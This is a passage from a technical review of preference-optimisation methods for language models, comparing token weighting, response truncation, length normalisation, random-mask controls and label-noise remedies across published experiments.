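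Editing takes one call to a strong model for each pair, and the edited pairs work with any preference loss. However, the earlier comparison of editors, in which the closest pairs performed poorly, suggests that the editor must understand the task.

### Training on the start of the response

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use an even simpler rule in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They cut both responses in every pair to the same fraction of their length and ignore the rest. In their example, one response opens by stating that 9.9 is greater than 9.11 and the other opens by stating the reverse, so the first sentence is enough to show which is better.

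They first tested the idea on reward models built from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows how often these models scored the better response higher on RewardBench, a public test set, after training on two collections of preference pairs.

| Share of each response kept | Skywork pairs | RLHFlow pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75.85% | 65.96% |
| 50% | 75.88% | 72.16% |
| 40% | 76.35% | 69.71% |
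| 33% | – | 62.44% |
| 25% | 69.92% | – |

Half of each response was enough with both collections, and shortening the responses raised accuracy by 6 points with the RLHFlow pairs. Qi and colleagues also report that DPO on the first half or less of each response did as well as or better than DPO on whole responses. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used GPT-4o to judge the answers to AlpacaEval prompts.

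Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in finished DPO models, whose predictions differ most from the reference model's near the start of an answer. They therefore tried to save effort during generation by having the DPO model write the first part of an answer and the reference model continue it. In another version, the DPO model chooses a token only where the two models' predictions diverge by more than a set amount. The researchers report that both versions gave a good balance between reward and divergence from the reference model.

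These results show that the early text is enough to learn many preferences, but not that the later text is irrelevant. Good openings usually lead to good continuations, so the second half might predict the label just as well. Training on second halves alone would test this. The reward models are also only indirect evidence about DPO, because they score texts but don't generate them.

Qi and colleagues themselves warn that if training changes only the first few tokens, a model may do well on benchmarks while moving further from what people want.

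A position rule also fails completely when the deciding words come late. If a model compares the digits of 9.9 and 9.11 first and gives its verdict in the last sentence, cutting the answer in half removes the verdict. If two structured records differ only in their last entry, their first halves are identical, so the pair gives DPO no gradient.

D2PO (2025) uses weights that decay gradually with position instead of a sharp cut. If each token counts 2% less than the one before it, for instance, the 50th token has a weight of about 0.37 and the 200th about 0.02. The weights of a response then add up to less than 50, however long it is. Decay therefore also limits the influence of length. This could account for part of any improvement, just as equal totals accounted for most of OTPO's gain.

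### Length normalisation, $\beta$ and learning rate

Dividing by length requires no information about individual tokens, and it can matter as much as token weights. In Huang and colleagues' tests, SimPO had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval than DPO with both starting models, while AttentionPO did with only one. SimPO also drops the reference model and adds a target margin, so dividing by length may not explain its whole lead.

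On the short therapy responses, where there was less variation in length to correct, SimPO had no consistent lead over DPO.

Fodeh and colleagues tried weighting whole examples as well as tokens. In PV-Miner, the most common broad label occurs 671 times and the rarest 108 times, so common labels dominate training. They gave each example a weight based on its rarest label, up to a limit:

$$\eta(\ell) = \frac{1 - \rho}{1 - \rho^{\,n_\ell}}$$

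Here $n_\ell$ is the number of times label $\ell$ occurs, and $\rho$ is a constant just below 1. With $\rho = 0.999$, the rarest broad label gets nearly five times the weight of the most common one. This weighting raised TAB-PO's average score by 0.6 points on PV-Miner and 0.4 on SciERC, compared with 0.8 and 0.4 for token weights.

The effect of $\beta$ varies greatly between experiments. TAB-PO was not very sensitive to it. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.75 lowered its SciERC score by 0.7 points, and lowering it to 0.25 made almost no difference. But lowering $\beta$ raised GAW-PO's average by far more than its lead over DPO in the main comparison. A comparison at a single value of a setting is weak evidence when changing that setting can shift a result by several times the difference between the methods.

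The therapy experiments also shared a learning rate of 0.00001 and three passes over the data in batches of 32. With 912 pairs, this gives only about 86 updates. A loss that changes the model quickly will be further along after 86 updates than one that changes it slowly, even if both would end in the same place.

More updates or a higher learning rate might therefore help DPO catch up with TD-DPO on sycophancy, though perhaps with more repetition. A fair test would give each loss the same number of trial settings and plot sycophancy against drift for every setting, much as Yoon and colleagues did with win rates for ConfPO and SimPO.

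### A random mask of the same size

A method that drops or reweights tokens also changes the size of the update and the balance between the two responses. A random-mask control separates these effects from the choice of tokens. If the method gives five of a response's eight tokens a weight of 2 and the other three a weight of 0.5, the control randomly shuffles those eight weights among the tokens. Any advantage over the control must then come from which tokens the method picked.

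Some methods have been tested against such a control and one with equal weights. Higher is better for all three results below, but each row uses a different measure.

| Method | Its own weights | Random | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfPO, Mistral base model (AlpacaEval) | 28.9 | 23.3 | 27.1 |
| AAO, Llama base model (Arena-Hard) | 41.0 | 25.4 | 26.0 |
| GAW-PO, small $\beta$ (benchmark average) | 47.8 | 44.5 | 45.7 |

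The random weights did worse than equal weights in every row, so beating a random mask is easier than beating equal weights. A method that beats only the random mask has no practical advantage over equal weights. AAO's lead also includes the effect of its two added loss terms.

Neither Lai and colleagues nor Fodeh and colleagues report such a control for their own methods. TD-DPO needs one because its weights shift emphasis between tokens and also increase the total weight of the rejected response. If about 60% of the rejected tokens are difference tokens, the average weight across all rejected tokens is 1.4, so the response counts 40% more than in DPO. Training with a weight of 1.4 on every rejected token would show the effect of this heavier penalty alone. For TAB-PO, the equivalent control would apply the likelihood term to randomly chosen tokens of the correct record.

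A random mask can be an unfairly weak control for two reasons. If it gives different weights to the two copies of the common prefix, their gradients no longer cancel, which adds noise that DPO doesn't have. Both copies should therefore get the same random weights. A fixed mask that drops tokens may also leave some of the deciding words out of training entirely. Drawing a new mask at each update avoids this because every deciding word is eventually included.

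The closest experiment to the missing one comes from distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. In the study EOPSA (September 2026), training on a selected 2% of tokens gave an average safety score 9.66 points higher than training on a random 2%.

This supports the idea that a model can learn much of what it needs to know about safety from a few tokens. But keeping so few tokens makes random selection an especially weak baseline. Suppose 5 tokens in a response of 200 matter. A random 2% is four tokens, which include at least one of the five only about 10% of the time. A random 40%, roughly the share that ConfPO keeps at first, includes at least one 92% of the time. Methods that keep many tokens should therefore have a smaller advantage over random selection. Distillation also has no rejected response whose gradient could cancel that of the shared text.

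### Which remedy suits which data

For near-identical pairs, the choice between token weights and simpler remedies depends mostly on how reliable the chosen response is. When annotators have checked it, as in record extraction, a likelihood term is the obvious first step, because it can also correct shared text on which DPO has no effect. Token weights then add less than a point. In edited conversations, the chosen response may still contain faults that a strong likelihood term would teach the model. Difference weights have the best results there, although those results come from a single group and a test set of 182 items.

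Long free-form answers differ in so many places that a text comparison marks nearly everything as different. Length normalisation is a sensible starting point, and using pairs that differ only by minimal edits can make a text comparison useful again. An estimator or a selection rule may improve results a little further, as SePO and ConfPO did over SimPO in their inventors' tests. Shortening the responses is worth trying if they state their conclusion early, but not if they reason first.

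The remedies that work best on clean near-identical pairs can reinforce the wrong response when labels are noisy. If someone swapped the apple responses by mistake, TD-DPO would double the penalty on "Not quite", and TAB-PO's likelihood term would keep raising the probability of "That's right" until the model was confident of it. TIS-DPO's results with swapped labels suggest that weights from an estimator trained on many pairs are safer.

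Removing suspect pairs is simpler than weighting tokens and may give most of the same benefit. In Zhu and colleagues' test with flipped labels, the best filtering method achieved about three quarters of PORT's gain over DPO.
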